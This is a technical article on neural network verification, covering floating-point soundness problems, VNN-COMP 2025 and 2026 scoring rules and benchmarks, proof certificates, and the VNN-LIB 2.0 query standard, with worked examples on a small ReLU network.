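Verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, so their bounds may be slightly wrong. Developers can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval between them always contains the exact value. This takes extra care, and not every tool does it. PyRAT's developers, for example, describe it as sound for floating-point numbers on CPUs but don't claim this for its GPU mode.

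Even careful rounding gives correct bounds only for the real-number function, which differs slightly from what the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for networks as deployed.

One could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no answer for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. An ONNX file also omits details that this kind of analysis needs, such as the order of additions.

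In VNN-COMP, most tools prove statements about real numbers, but the organisers check counterexamples by running the network in floating point.

### Two sets of results in 2025

In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to rounding and write that they had not noticed the problem in earlier competitions. They published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample is valid only if the network's output in the organisers' environment satisfies the query exactly, while the second allows an error of up to 10⁻⁶.

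The tolerance protects a tool that found a genuine counterexample on its own hardware, but it can also make an unsat query count as sat. The example network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1), with x0 in [0, 0.5] and x1 in [0, 1], never outputs more than 0.5, so the query y0 ≥ 0.5000005 is unsat. Rounding does not blur this difference, since 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. But if a tool submits the input (0.5, 0), the output misses the threshold by 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ this counts as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly answered unsat loses 150 points.

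The table shows both sets of results for the regular track.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
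| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swap places, and the other tools keep theirs. The official ranking uses the results without tolerance.

Every tool had the same number of credited sat answers in both versions, so only the verdicts on unsat answers changed. Apparently a counterexample that failed the exact check still earned its points, but the organisers did not count it as evidence against tools that had answered unsat.

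As a result, contradictory answers could both earn points. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances about a network that classifies sentences. Without the tolerance, α,β-CROWN got credit for 647 sat answers and SobolBox for 795 unsat answers. That makes 1,442 answers for 1,080 instances, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 362 of them. With the tolerance, 382 more of SobolBox's unsat answers counted as wrong, and its points on safeNLP fell from 6,950 to −54,170. Its final score fell by only about 64 points, because the score for a benchmark cannot go below zero.

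NNV's loss came from CIFAR100, an image benchmark. NNV had answered unsat on 190 of the 200 instances, far more than any other tool, and 19 of these answers were counted as wrong once the tolerance was applied. Its score on this benchmark dropped from 100 to 0, which put it behind nnenum. For some larger networks, NNV's developers use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. This may explain the errors, although the report does not link the method to this benchmark.

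NeuralSAT lost 84 points on SoundnessBench and regained about 14 elsewhere, mainly because NNV no longer had the top score on CIFAR100. Outsiders can tell which version of the results was right only on SoundnessBench, because its designers built a counterexample into each of the 50 instances. Under the stricter test for counterexamples, which allowed no tolerance, NeuralSAT earned points for 12 false unsat answers on this benchmark and CORA for 18. With tolerance, all 30 counted as wrong.

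Neither version is reliable in general. The tolerance gave the right verdicts on SoundnessBench but would give a wrong one on y0 ≥ 0.5000005.

### The rule for 2026

For 2026 the organisers separated two questions: whether a tool deserves points for a counterexample, and whether the counterexample refutes another tool's unsat answer.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0), on the CPU of the machine the team chose. If the output satisfies the query exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any unsat answer. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

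Here is how the rule applies to the example network, with the same input ranges as before:

| Query | Submitted input | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y0 ≥ 0.4 | (0.5, 0) | correct, and refutes unsat answers |
| y0 ≥ 0.5000005 | (0.5, 0) | correct with tolerance, but refutes nothing |
| y0 ≥ 0.5000005 | (0.5000005, 0) | wrong, because x0 is outside its range |
| y0 ≥ 0.501 | (0.5, 0) | wrong, because the output misses by 0.001 |

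A correct unsat answer to the second query is now safe. However, the false sat answer also earns 10 points, and the tolerance that allows this is a hundred times larger than in 2025. The rule also accepts a false unsat answer when every counterexample the tools find is too close to the boundary to pass the exact check.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They point out that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the exact value of the real-number function. Fixing its version and the processor type makes the verdicts reproducible, but a borderline counterexample might get a different verdict with other software.

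Rounding can also make a tool fail the exact input check. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the query limits an input to at most 0.1 and a tool sets it to that limit in 32-bit arithmetic, the stored value is outside the range.

This may partly explain why some tools had many more wrong answers in 2026. NeuralSAT had 94, of which 86 were on safeNLP, where it had made no errors the year before. Both reports list the same version of its code. nnenum also went from no errors on safeNLP to 54. The organisers had drawn new instances, but different sentences seem less likely than a change in the check to cause so many errors.

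The count of wrong answers also includes sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, even if the instance is sat. Agate had the most wrong answers, with 955. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples in its output. On safeNLP, 661 of its answers counted as wrong, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 662 instances, so Agate had probably recognised nearly all of these as sat but failed to give valid counterexamples. Among the other tools, SuperSimple had 14 wrong answers, ACT had 10, SobolBox had 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each.

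### Benchmarks with known answers

A verifier loses points for a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a counterexample. Removing instances with easy counterexamples therefore makes a benchmark less useful for detecting errors. The designers of ViT, a benchmark of small vision transformers, removed such instances to make it harder, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. For CIFAR100, the same team deliberately kept about 18 percent of instances with counterexamples.

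SoundnessBench, also by the α,β-CROWN team, includes instances with known counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find with the usual attack, projected gradient descent. This attack starts from a permitted input, moves it step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. A tool that tries the attack, finds nothing and then relies on faulty bounds will answer unsat, which is known to be wrong because a counterexample exists.

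In 2025 α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples and NeuralSAT found 30. No other tool got credit for any. α,β-CROWN is the benchmark designers' own tool, but they kept the networks simple so that most verifiers could read them.

Because every instance was sat, a developer could have avoided all penalties by never answering unsat on this benchmark. The 2026 version has 60 instances and two networks, and is no longer described as having only sat instances. Five tools each got credit for 14 unsat answers. α,β-CROWN solved 59 instances but answered one wrongly, and scored 440 points. The new verifier vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool, solved 53, gave no wrong answers and won the benchmark with 530 points.

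Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark rewrites 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable SAT formulas as neural networks, so the correct answers are known. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and three literals per clause. The construction represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not p" as 1 − p, and it resembles the NP-completeness proof for network verification.

Each clause becomes one node, which computes ReLU(1 − sum of the entries). For the clause (p or not q or r), the sum is p + (1 − q) + r, so the node computes

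ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r)

This is 1 if q is true and p and r are false, the only assignment that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise. (The example network is also such a node, since ReLU(x0 − x1) corresponds to the clause "not x0 or x1".) The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all these nodes, so it is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 or less if it violates any.

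As in the NP-completeness proof, inputs strictly between 0 and 1 could satisfy the query even if the formula has no solution. The network therefore has a second output, y2, which adds up

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all inputs x. This is the expression that repairs the NP-completeness proof, written slightly differently, so each term is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The query requires y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. With two inputs of 0.5, for example, y2 is 1, so the query rejects them.

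Manino and colleagues describe how to generate formulas with a known answer for a similar set of networks written in C. For a satisfiable formula, they choose an assignment and then add random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "p and not p" and repeatedly replace a clause with two longer copies, one with "or q" added and the other with "or not q". Since q is either true or false, the two copies together are equivalent to the original clause. Applying this step to both p and "not p" produces the formula with all four possible clauses over p and q.

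Rounding can hardly explain wrong answers on this benchmark. In a satisfiable instance, the solution consists of zeros and ones, so the network only adds small whole numbers and every computer gets the same result. In an unsatisfiable instance, the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ makes no difference. If y2 is at most 0.0001, every input lies within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause, so the three entries of that clause add up to at most 0.0003 before rounding. The clause's node then returns at least 0.9997, and y1 is at most 0.0003 instead of 1.

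In 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. In 2026 four tools solved all of them. CORA made one error, and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline verifier, made 14.

Both benchmarks cover only a small part of what verifiers do. SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, and SoundnessBench uses only the most common operators, so neither would reveal a bug in the bounds for sine or softmax. The organisers do not yet use the known answers for scoring. If they had done so in 2025, the 30 false unsat answers on SoundnessBench would have counted as wrong in both versions of the results. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, the organisers say they will explore scoring with known answers.

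### Unsat answers without evidence

On most benchmarks nobody knows the answers in advance, and an unsat answer stands unless someone refutes it. SobolBox gives unsat answers without proving them. It samples many inputs, uses optimisation to look for the highest and lowest outputs nearby, and answers unsat if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

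In the official 2025 results, SobolBox got credit for 1,122 unsat answers, the third most of the seven tools and more than PyRAT's 1,074. Many of these answers were right. On the LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, SobolBox solved all 60 instances, as the best verifiers did. But VNN-COMP gives a tool the same 10 points whether it proves its answer or guesses well.

ACT's result on the ViT benchmark in 2026 is harder to judge. The tool, from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and vibecheck on 111. Nobody submitted a valid counterexample, so ACT received full points and α,β-CROWN scored only 61.5 on the benchmark. A bug seems at least as likely as an exceptionally good method for transformers, because ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR100 against α,β-CROWN's 127, and it made seven errors on another benchmark with 72 instances.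 Every tool would have finished in the same place overall if ACT had received no points on ViT.

ACT tests for such bugs by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with its computed bounds. If the bounds put y0 between 0 and 0.4 and a run returns 0.5, the bounds are wrong. But passing this test doesn't prove that the bounds are right, since the sample may miss an input whose output falls outside them.

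### What a proof could contain

A proof certificate would settle these cases. For a ReLU network, the certificate can follow the verifier's case splits. Suppose the example network has a second layer that triples the output, z = 3·y0, and the query is z ≥ 2. Since y0 is at most 0.5, z is at most 1.5, so the query is unsat.

If the ReLU is inactive, y0 and z are both 0, which contradicts z ≥ 2. If it is active, the network consists of two equations:

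y0 − x0 + x1 = 0
z − 3·y0 = 0

Multiply the first by 3 and add the second. The terms with y0 cancel, which leaves

z − 3·x0 + 3·x1 = 0

But z is at least 2, x0 at most 0.5 and x1 at least 0, so the left side is at least 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5 and cannot be 0. The certificate only needs to record the split and, for the active case, the multipliers 3 and 1. A small program can repeat the addition and confirm the contradiction without searching. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution.

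The verifier can find the multipliers with ordinary, slightly inaccurate arithmetic. If it records 2.99 instead of 3, a small multiple of y0 remains, and the sum becomes

z − 0.01·y0 − 2.99·x0 + 2.99·x1 = 0

With y0 at most 0.5, the left side is still at least 2 − 0.005 − 1.495 = 0.5. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier can make a certificate fail but cannot make a false one pass.

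Certificate size is a problem for larger networks. If a verifier ends up with a million cases and the network has 1,000 equations, storing a four-byte multiplier for each equation in each case takes four gigabytes. Checking one case also takes roughly as many multiplications as running the network once, so checking them all is like running the network a million times in slower, exact arithmetic. SAT solvers also log a lot, but each step is just a short list of integers.

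Research on such certificates is several years old. Ladner and colleagues cite *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which two of Reluplex's developers co-wrote. They also cite *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. Three of the competition's 2026 organisers know the subject, having helped write the last two papers.

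Compulsory proofs nevertheless remain a "longer term goal" in the 2026 report, as they were in the 2025 one. SAT organisers could introduce them in 2013 because most solvers worked in a similar way and needed only a small change to log their learned clauses. Verifiers differ more, since some split inputs, others split ReLUs, and many compute bounds without solving a set of linear equations. Their developers would have to agree on a format that covers all these methods. The benchmarks also contain sigmoid, softmax and sine, and a checker would need trusted rules for each, much as an SMT proof needs rules for every theory. SobolBox and the statistical method in NNV could not supply proofs.

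Certificates would expose faulty verifiers, but a program could still behave differently from the real-number function it implements. A valid certificate could show that the real-number SoftSign function never decreases, even though the 32-bit version returns a smaller value at 15.000003 than at 15.

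## VNN-LIB 2.0, released in December 2025

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file declares every variable as a real number, even if the network computes with 32-bit numbers. The author of a query therefore cannot state whether a verifier may ignore rounding. In July 2025 Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia sent the field's mailing list a draft of a new version that dealt with this and several other defects. He wrote in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025) that two of his master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, were working on it with help from the Italian team behind Version 1.0. He announced the finished standard on 14 December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025).

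### Four defects of Version 1.0

Johnson (2025), in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, describes formal verification as proving that a model meets a specification, where both have a precise syntax and semantics. VNN-LIB 1.0 had neither. Roy and colleagues, who cite Johnson's paper and the one by Cordeiro and colleagues for this criticism, list four defects:

- Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so developers implemented variants that are incompatible with each other.
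- It assumed a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor, so people had to merge networks to compare them.
- It had no types, so an author could not choose between real and floating-point numbers.
- It had no semantics, meaning no rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from a file. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem.

Cordeiro and colleagues also complained that writing a one-line mathematical robustness property in VNN-LIB takes a couple of thousand lines, even for small images. They added that a query cannot refer to a dataset, although people usually want to check robustness around many images.

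### Why ONNX makes this harder than SMT-LIB

The developers of SMT-LIB could define division in the standard itself because an SMT-LIB script contains the whole problem. But a VNN-LIB problem also includes a network stored in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics.

Cordeiro and colleagues give the convolution operator as an example. In September 2024, its documentation explained the calculation only in one sentence, stating that the operator takes an input tensor and a filter and computes the output. This left open whether the operator reverses the filter before applying it, as in mathematics, or applies it as it stands, as machine learning frameworks usually do. One can write the example network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) as a convolution of (x0, x1) with the filter (1, −1), followed by ReLU. If the operator reversed the filter, the network would compute ReLU(x1 − x0) instead.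 With x0 in [0, 0.5] and x1 in [0, 1], the query y0 ≥ 0.8 is unsat for the original network and sat for the reversed one, for example at (0, 1).

Verifiers handle this the same way in practice, but only because their developers know how PyTorch does it. Other operators have the same problem, and their descriptions refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical, crediting ONNX with a mathematical semantics that "more or less" meets the paper's first objective.

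ONNX also keeps changing. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators, while Jajal and colleagues counted 154 in 2023. If VNN-LIB defined each operator itself, it would need a new version for every ONNX release.

### The ONNX safety profile

In 2024 members of the ONNX community formed a working group, now called SONNX ("Safe ONNX"), to define a subset of ONNX for safety-critical systems. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA. They want to be able to certify machine learning for uses such as aircraft, which requires an exact description of what the software should compute.

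SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows the group's method. It contains specifications and code for a small set of operators. Each operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, followed by two formal specifications written in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. The abstract specification defines the mathematical result. The concrete one is a program that works on arrays as C stores them, with a proof that it computes what the abstract one requires. SMT solvers such as Alt-Ergo, Z3 and cvc5 do much of the proving. Why3 then generates C code from the program, and people who write faster implementations can test them against this code.

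A companion paper from the group covers whole ONNX graphs. Both papers were for workshops and conferences in July 2026. So far the group has a method and some definitions, but no profile that VNN-LIB could refer to. Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort "embryonic" in 2025. Jenn presented "initial results" in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, and Roy and colleagues report that the group has announced no release date.

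*TorchLean* (2026) describes another approach, in which the user defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean. Execution and verification then use the same definition of what the network computes, though the fast numerical routines underneath remain unverified.

### Network theories

Rather than wait for a semantics of ONNX, Roy and colleagues listed the information VNN-LIB requires about a model format and defined the language in terms of that list. They call anything that supplies this information a network theory, written Ψ. The table shows the main parts of a network theory, with the example network on the right.

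| What the format must supply | For the example network in ONNX |
|---|---|
| Element types, and the set of values each one stands for | float32, the 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Tensors | the input (0.5, 0), with shape [1, 2] |
| Models, and the types of their inputs and outputs | the ONNX file, from float32 [1, 2] to float32 [1, 1] |
| References to the outputs of nodes | "S" for the sum, "Y" for the result of the ReLU |
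| The function that computes each node's output | S = x0 − x1 and Y = ReLU(S) |
| Comparison and arithmetic | ≤, + and × on 32-bit numbers |

A theory must also define when two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same graph but possibly different weights.

VNN-LIB 2.0 takes Ψ as a parameter, and each ONNX opset supplies a different Ψ. When ONNX gains a new number format, only Ψ changes. In principle, Ψ could also describe PyTorch's own files.

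The query file does not specify an opset. The verifier reads the version from the ONNX file, so the answer to a query can depend on that file's opset. Softmax, for example, changed in opset 13. If a network consists only of softmax with its default settings and its output has shape [1, 2, 3], the six outputs add up to 1 in opset 12 and 2 in opset 13. The query whether their sum can be 1.5 or more is therefore unsat in opset 12 and sat in opset 13. Roy and colleagues therefore want people to record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version of any result, which people don't always do now.

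The weakness of this solution is that nobody can fill in a complete Ψ for any opset until someone writes down what all its operators do. If two verifiers disagree because they implement an operator differently, VNN-LIB 2.0 alone does not determine which is wrong, whereas a DIMACS or SMT-LIB file would be enough to settle a disagreement between two solvers.

The definition is still useful, because many facts about queries hold for every Ψ. For example, verifiers often split an "A or B" query into two queries and answer sat if either is sat. This step is correct whatever the network computes, since any input that satisfies "A or B" satisfies A or B individually. A single proof of such a fact now covers all versions of ONNX.

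### The example network in the new syntax

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file consists of a version number, one or more network declarations, and then the assertions. In the grammar of Roy and colleagues, the question of whether the example network can reach 0.4 looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
    (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
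(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.4))
```

X is now a whole tensor, with one row and two columns, and X[0,1] is the element in row 0 and column 1. Indices start at 0, and every dimension needs one. In a colour image of shape [1, 3, 32, 32], the green value at row 2 and column 5 is X[0,1,2,5]. In Version 1.0 it was X_1093, and everyone had to agree on how to compute that number.

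The user connects f to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, rather than naming the file in the declaration. The names X and Y need not occur in the file, so a query still works after someone exports the model again and the converter chooses different names.

A network can have several inputs and outputs, such as an image and a list of facts about it. The verifier matches the inputs and outputs declared in the query to those in the ONNX file by order. If a network takes two camera images of the same size and a new export swaps them, the query will constrain the wrong image without raising an error.

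Authors can also refer to values inside the network. For the sum before the ReLU, one adds this line between the input and the output:

```
    (declare-hidden S float32 [1,1] "S")
```

The assertion (<= S[0,0] 0.0) then restricts the query to inputs that leave the ReLU inactive. The name in quotation marks must match the one in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the network can break such a query.

Assertions look much like those in Version 1.0, but converting old files takes more than renaming variables. "And" and "or" now require at least two arguments, whereas robustness queries in Version 1.0 often put a single comparison inside an "and". Equality is written "==" rather than "=" as in SMT-LIB. The grammar also permits both -0.5 and (- 0.5), which had caused trouble for parsers.

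Assertions can contain arithmetic. Suppose the output should stay within 0.3 of 0.5·x0, a property that previously required extra layers in the ONNX file:

```
(assert (or
    (>= (- Y[0,0] (* 0.5 X[0,0])) 0.3)
    (<= (- Y[0,0] (* 0.5 X[0,0])) -0.3)))
```

Sources disagree on whether this is new. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things Version 1.0 could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are the same in both versions. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so no document settles the question.

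The new syntax makes files only a little shorter. The query for a CIFAR-10 image now needs one input declaration instead of 3,072, but it still needs 6,144 bounds because an assertion cannot refer to all elements of a tensor at once.

### Two networks in one query

To check that the output of f never falls when x0 rises and x1 stays the same, the author can now declare the network twice:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

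(declare-network f
    (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
    (equal-to f)
    (declare-input  V float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output W float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= V[0,0] X[0,0]) (<= V[0,0] 0.5)))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))

(assert (< W[0,0] Y[0,0]))
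```

The line "equal-to f" means that f and g are the same model file. (Roy and colleagues call the second network in their example "f-copy", although their grammar does not allow hyphens in names.) The last assertion describes the violation, in which the run with the larger x0 has the smaller output.

To see that the query is unsat, write x0, x1 for the inputs of f and v0, v1 for those of g, and go through the cases:

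- If the ReLU in f is inactive, then Y is 0. W is never negative, so W < Y is impossible.
- If both ReLUs are active, then W − Y = (v0 − v1) − (x0 − x1) = v0 − x0, because v1 = x1. This is at least 0.
- If the ReLU in f is active and the one in g is not, then x0 − x1 > 0 and v0 − v1 ≤ 0. But v0 − v1 is at least x0 − x1, so this case cannot occur.

Rounding does not change the answer here. It can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order, and each run rounds only once, after the subtraction.

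The verifier can now work on the original file instead of a new file built from two copies. The problem is no easier to solve, and some verifiers will merge the networks internally. Agate, for example, converts the ONNX file and the query into a single model, according to Ladner and colleagues.

The verifier can use the fact that the two networks are equal, since a bound it derives for one copy may also hold for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency "drastically", but they give no measurements.

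VNN-LIB 2.0 provides "isomorphic-to" for networks with the same graph and different weights. An author might use it to check that retraining has not changed a network too much. Suppose retraining turns f into g(x0, x1) = ReLU(0.9·x0 − x1). For the same input, the two sums differ by 0.1·x0, which is at most 0.05, and ReLU never increases a difference. The outputs therefore cannot differ by 0.1, so a query for such a difference is unsat.

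A network declared with "equal-to" or "isomorphic-to" cannot be the target of another such statement. With three copies of a network, for example, the second and third must both refer to the first. This rule prevents circular references without limiting what can be expressed, because two networks that equal a third also equal each other.

### Types

The typing rules let a program reject some mistakes before verification starts. For the declarations above, it would reject each of the following lines:

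| Assertion | Reason |
|---|---|
| (<= X[0,2] 0.5) | X has only two columns |
| (<= X[0] 0.5) | one index is missing |
| (<= 0.0 1.0) | there is no variable to determine the type |

If Y had the type int32, (<= Y[0,0] 0.5) would normally be invalid too, since 0.5 is not an integer.

The rules also require the ONNX file's inputs and outputs to have the declared shapes and, except in the real-valued queries described below, the declared number types. This catches some mistakes in the order of dimensions. For example, a query written for images of shape [1, 3, 32, 32] will not run on a network that expects [1, 32, 32, 3]. The requirement does not catch such mistakes if the network takes the image as a flat list of 3,072 numbers, or if a verifier reorders the dimensions wrongly after loading the file.

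Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and so must all the terms of a sum. The standard does not yet allow adding a float16 number to a float32 number, although this would be harmless because every float16 value is also a float32 value.

This makes it inconvenient to compare a network with a quantised version that stores its numbers in a smaller format, which is one of the uses Roy and colleagues have in mind. "Isomorphic-to" allows the two networks to have different number types, but an assertion cannot then compare their outputs directly. Either the quantised network has to convert its output back to the larger format first, or the specification's author has to declare everything as real.

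### What sat means

The definition of satisfiability follows the way one would check a counterexample by hand. Given a query and a model file for each declared network:

1. Choose a value for every declared input.
2. Compute all hidden values and outputs from these inputs, using the functions that Ψ supplies.
3. Insert the values into the assertions and evaluate them.

The query is sat if some choice in step 1 makes every assertion true, and unsat otherwise. For the first query above, X = (0.5, 0) gives Y = 0.5, and all five assertions hold.

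In symbols, for models M and a set A of assertions, the query is sat exactly when

∃X such that every a ∈ A is true in Δ(M, X)

where Δ(M, X) is the list of all variables with the values from steps 1 and 2. Only the inputs are free to vary, which a VNN-LIB 1.0 file did not express. A sat answer under the new definition consists only of inputs, which suits VNN-COMP, where the organisers already ignore the outputs that a tool reports.

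### Rounding and the type "real"

In a float32 query, the inputs range over 32-bit numbers and the network computes with rounding. Most verifiers ignore rounding, so they do not solve this problem. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude them from the standard, so they added the type "real", which explicitly permits a verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers. A query that uses "real" for one variable must use it for all of them.

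Choosing "real" or "float32" can change the answer. For the activation function SoftSign with inputs from 0 to 20, the monotonicity query is unsat with "real" but sat with "float32", because rounding makes the computed value decrease slightly at inputs just above 15. Both answers are correct because these are separate queries in Version 2.0, whereas Version 1.0 would have used the same file for both.

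Types could also settle some disputes about inputs at the edge of their range. In a real-valued query, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so it violates the bound X[0,0] ≤ 0.1. In a float32 query, Ψ determines which number "0.1" stands for, and the input is allowed if that number is the nearest 32-bit number.

"Real" is easier to define than "float32". Ψ must assign one function to each model, but ONNX does not fix the order of additions, and that order can change the rounded result. A complete theory for float32 would have to choose an order, and would then describe only the machines that use it. Until someone makes that choice, only real-valued queries have a clear meaning for large networks, and in answering them the verifier may ignore how the network actually runs.

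### Agda, parsers and the command line

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant. Agda rejects definitions that do not match each other, such as when a construct has a syntax but no meaning. The Agda version can serve as a basis for machine-checked proofs about verifiers and translators, but it does not show that any existing verifier is correct.

A C++ library for everyday use parses and type-checks queries, and it has versions for Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues also mention one for OCaml. Daggitt reports that the parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Developers no longer have to write their own parsers, which should remove many of the small differences between tools.

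The Python package can also rewrite a query for verifiers that expect a simpler form. According to VNN-LIB's description of the package, it can turn the assertions into an "or" over cases and convert a query to the form that earlier VNN-COMPs used. A developer can thus keep most of the old code. The conversion has a price for complicated queries, since 20 assertions with two alternatives each become 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. (Version 1.0 of the package reads Version 2.0 of the language, which is bound to confuse someone.)

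A verifier can conform to the standard without supporting the whole language. As in SMT-LIB, the standard defines named fragments of the language, and a verifier reports which ones it supports through a command called "supports". For example, a tool that handles only single networks can reject the monotonicity query with a clear message.

VNN-LIB's solver database collects these reports. A script installs each registered verifier, runs "supports" and stores the result. Users can then search for verifiers that handle, say, polynomial arithmetic and convolution. The entries are self-reported, so their accuracy depends on the verifiers' developers.

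The standard also specifies how another program starts a verifier and passes it the files. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to replace part of their own infrastructure with this interface next year.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB 2.0 does not address the complaints about length and datasets, and people writing properties still have to negate them by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues see higher-level languages that produce VNN-LIB as the natural solution, and they discuss two, Vehicle and CAISAR.

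In Vehicle, the user writes the property itself. For the example network, it might look like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall x0 x1 .
    0 <= x0 <= 0.5 and 0 <= x1 <= 1 => f [x0, x1] ! 0 < 0.8
```

Vehicle negates this and generates the query. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that one property may need several queries, and that Vehicle then combines their answers. Suppose the output should always stay below 0.8 but reach 0.4 for at least one input. Vehicle needs one query for y0 ≥ 0.8 and another for y0 ≥ 0.4. The property holds if the first is unsat and the second is sat, which is the case here. Someone handling the files by hand would have to remember that the second query should return sat.

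A user can also load a dataset and check robustness for every image with a few lines of Vehicle code. The program stores a fingerprint of each network and dataset with the results, so it can later detect whether any file has changed.

Translating a property into VNN-LIB is harder than translating it into SMT-LIB, because even Version 2.0 has no variables apart from the values in the networks. Suppose a user wants f(a + b, a) < 0.8 for all a and b between 0 and 0.5. An SMT-LIB script could declare a and b, but a translator to VNN-LIB has to eliminate them by solving x0 = a + b and x1 = a, which gives a = x1 and b = x0 − x1. The input constraints become 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ x0 − x1 ≤ 0.5. The output is always b, which is at most 0.5, so the query y0 ≥ 0.8 is unsat.

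Some properties cannot be translated. Vehicle rejects products of quantified variables, and it cannot handle a "for all" with a "there exists" inside it, such as "for every y there is an x with f(x) = y". A verifier searches for a single input, but this property would need a different x for each y.

Vehicle can write VNN-LIB files, but Marabou is the only verifier it can run directly. Vehicle also does not check whether a verifier supports the layers in a network. The standard command line and the "supports" command could help with both problems, because the same code would work with every conforming verifier.

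CAISAR already connects to more verifiers and can make several work together. Its language is based on Why3's WhyML, which SONNX also uses for its operators. VNN-LIB had no formal syntax in 2023, so CAISAR's developers added VNN-LIB output "as supported by" two particular verifiers, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, according to the change log. The same release could also translate ONNX networks to SMT-LIB for ordinary SMT solvers.

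Cordeiro and colleagues see a drawback in CAISAR's simpler type system, which makes users state the size of an image as a separate condition. In Vehicle the size is part of the image's type, so Vehicle detects a mismatch before verification. Vehicle can also pass a verified property on to Agda for use as one step in a proof about a larger system, such as a vehicle that the network steers.

### What Version 2.0 still lacks

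If a query involves several networks, all their files must use the same opset, or the verifier should report an error. This can be a problem for users comparing an old network with its replacement, since the two may well come from different versions of the export software. If the opsets differ, users have to convert one of the files first, and are then verifying the converted file instead of the original. Roy and colleagues say that relaxing this rule is under discussion, as some opsets are compatible with each other.

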